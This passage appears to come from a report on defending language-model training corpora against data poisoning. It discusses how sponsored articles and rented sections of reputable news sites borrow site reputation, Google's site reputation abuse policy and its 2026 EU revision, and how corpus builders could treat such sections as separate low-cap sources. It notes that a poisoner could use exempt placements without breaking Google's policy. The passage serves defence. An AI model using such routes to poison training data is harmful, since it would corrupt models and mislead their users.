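They did not study sponsored articles, which publishers put on their own pages like any other article. Companies already pay for such space because of the host's reputation. Google explains in *Annex 1* (2026), a submission to the UK's competition regulator, that it uses a site's overall reputation to rank every page on it, including new ones. The same text can therefore rank higher on a respected site. The arrangement Google sees most often is a coupon company running a section of a newspaper's website. Google received more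 than 1,000 complaints about such practices before it introduced a policy against them in March 2024.

Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) defines site reputation abuse as publishing third-party pages on a site to exploit its ranking signals. The current policy exempts forums, comment sections, press release services and syndicated news. It also allows sponsored articles whose purpose is to reach the publication's readers directly. A poisoner could use any of these without breaking the policy, because the policy concerns attempts to manipulate search rankings.

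Google's reviewers look at whether a section matches the rest of the site in design and quality, who takes responsibility for it, and whether the same text appears elsewhere. A corpus builder could look for the same signs, but Google warns that no single one is decisive. One of its examples of an acceptable coupon section runs on different publishing software from the main site.

The European Commission objected that Google's site reputation policy demoted news sites for hosting content from commercial partners, and opened an investigation. Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) announced that from 30 August, manual penalties would no longer affect results for users in the European Economic Area. Google may instead treat the section with the partner content as separate from the main site, so that over time it ranks on its own merits. According to Reuters' *Alphabet's Google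 changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026), the Commission welcomed the change and said the old policy had unfairly penalised publishers.

The European version is a better model for corpus builders because it lets them separate a section without proving why somebody paid for it. A builder can treat coupons.newspaper.example, or a folder that an outside company runs, as a new source with a low cap. The section then loses the benefit of the newspaper's reputation, but some of its text can still enter the corpus. This works for rented sections but not for a single sponsored article among a newspaper's own stories.

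It is unclear how common such articles are in training data. *Paid to Look Like Truth* (2026) found that about 35% of news sites worldwide had carried at least one ad for a domain with deceptive advertorials, which are ads that look like news articles. Those advertorials were on separate domains, so a corpus builder can apply the usual controls to them. The study left paid articles on the news sites themselves for future work, and no one seems to have published a count of them in Common Crawl. They would be hard to count automatically because advertorials often have the same page structure as ordinary articles.
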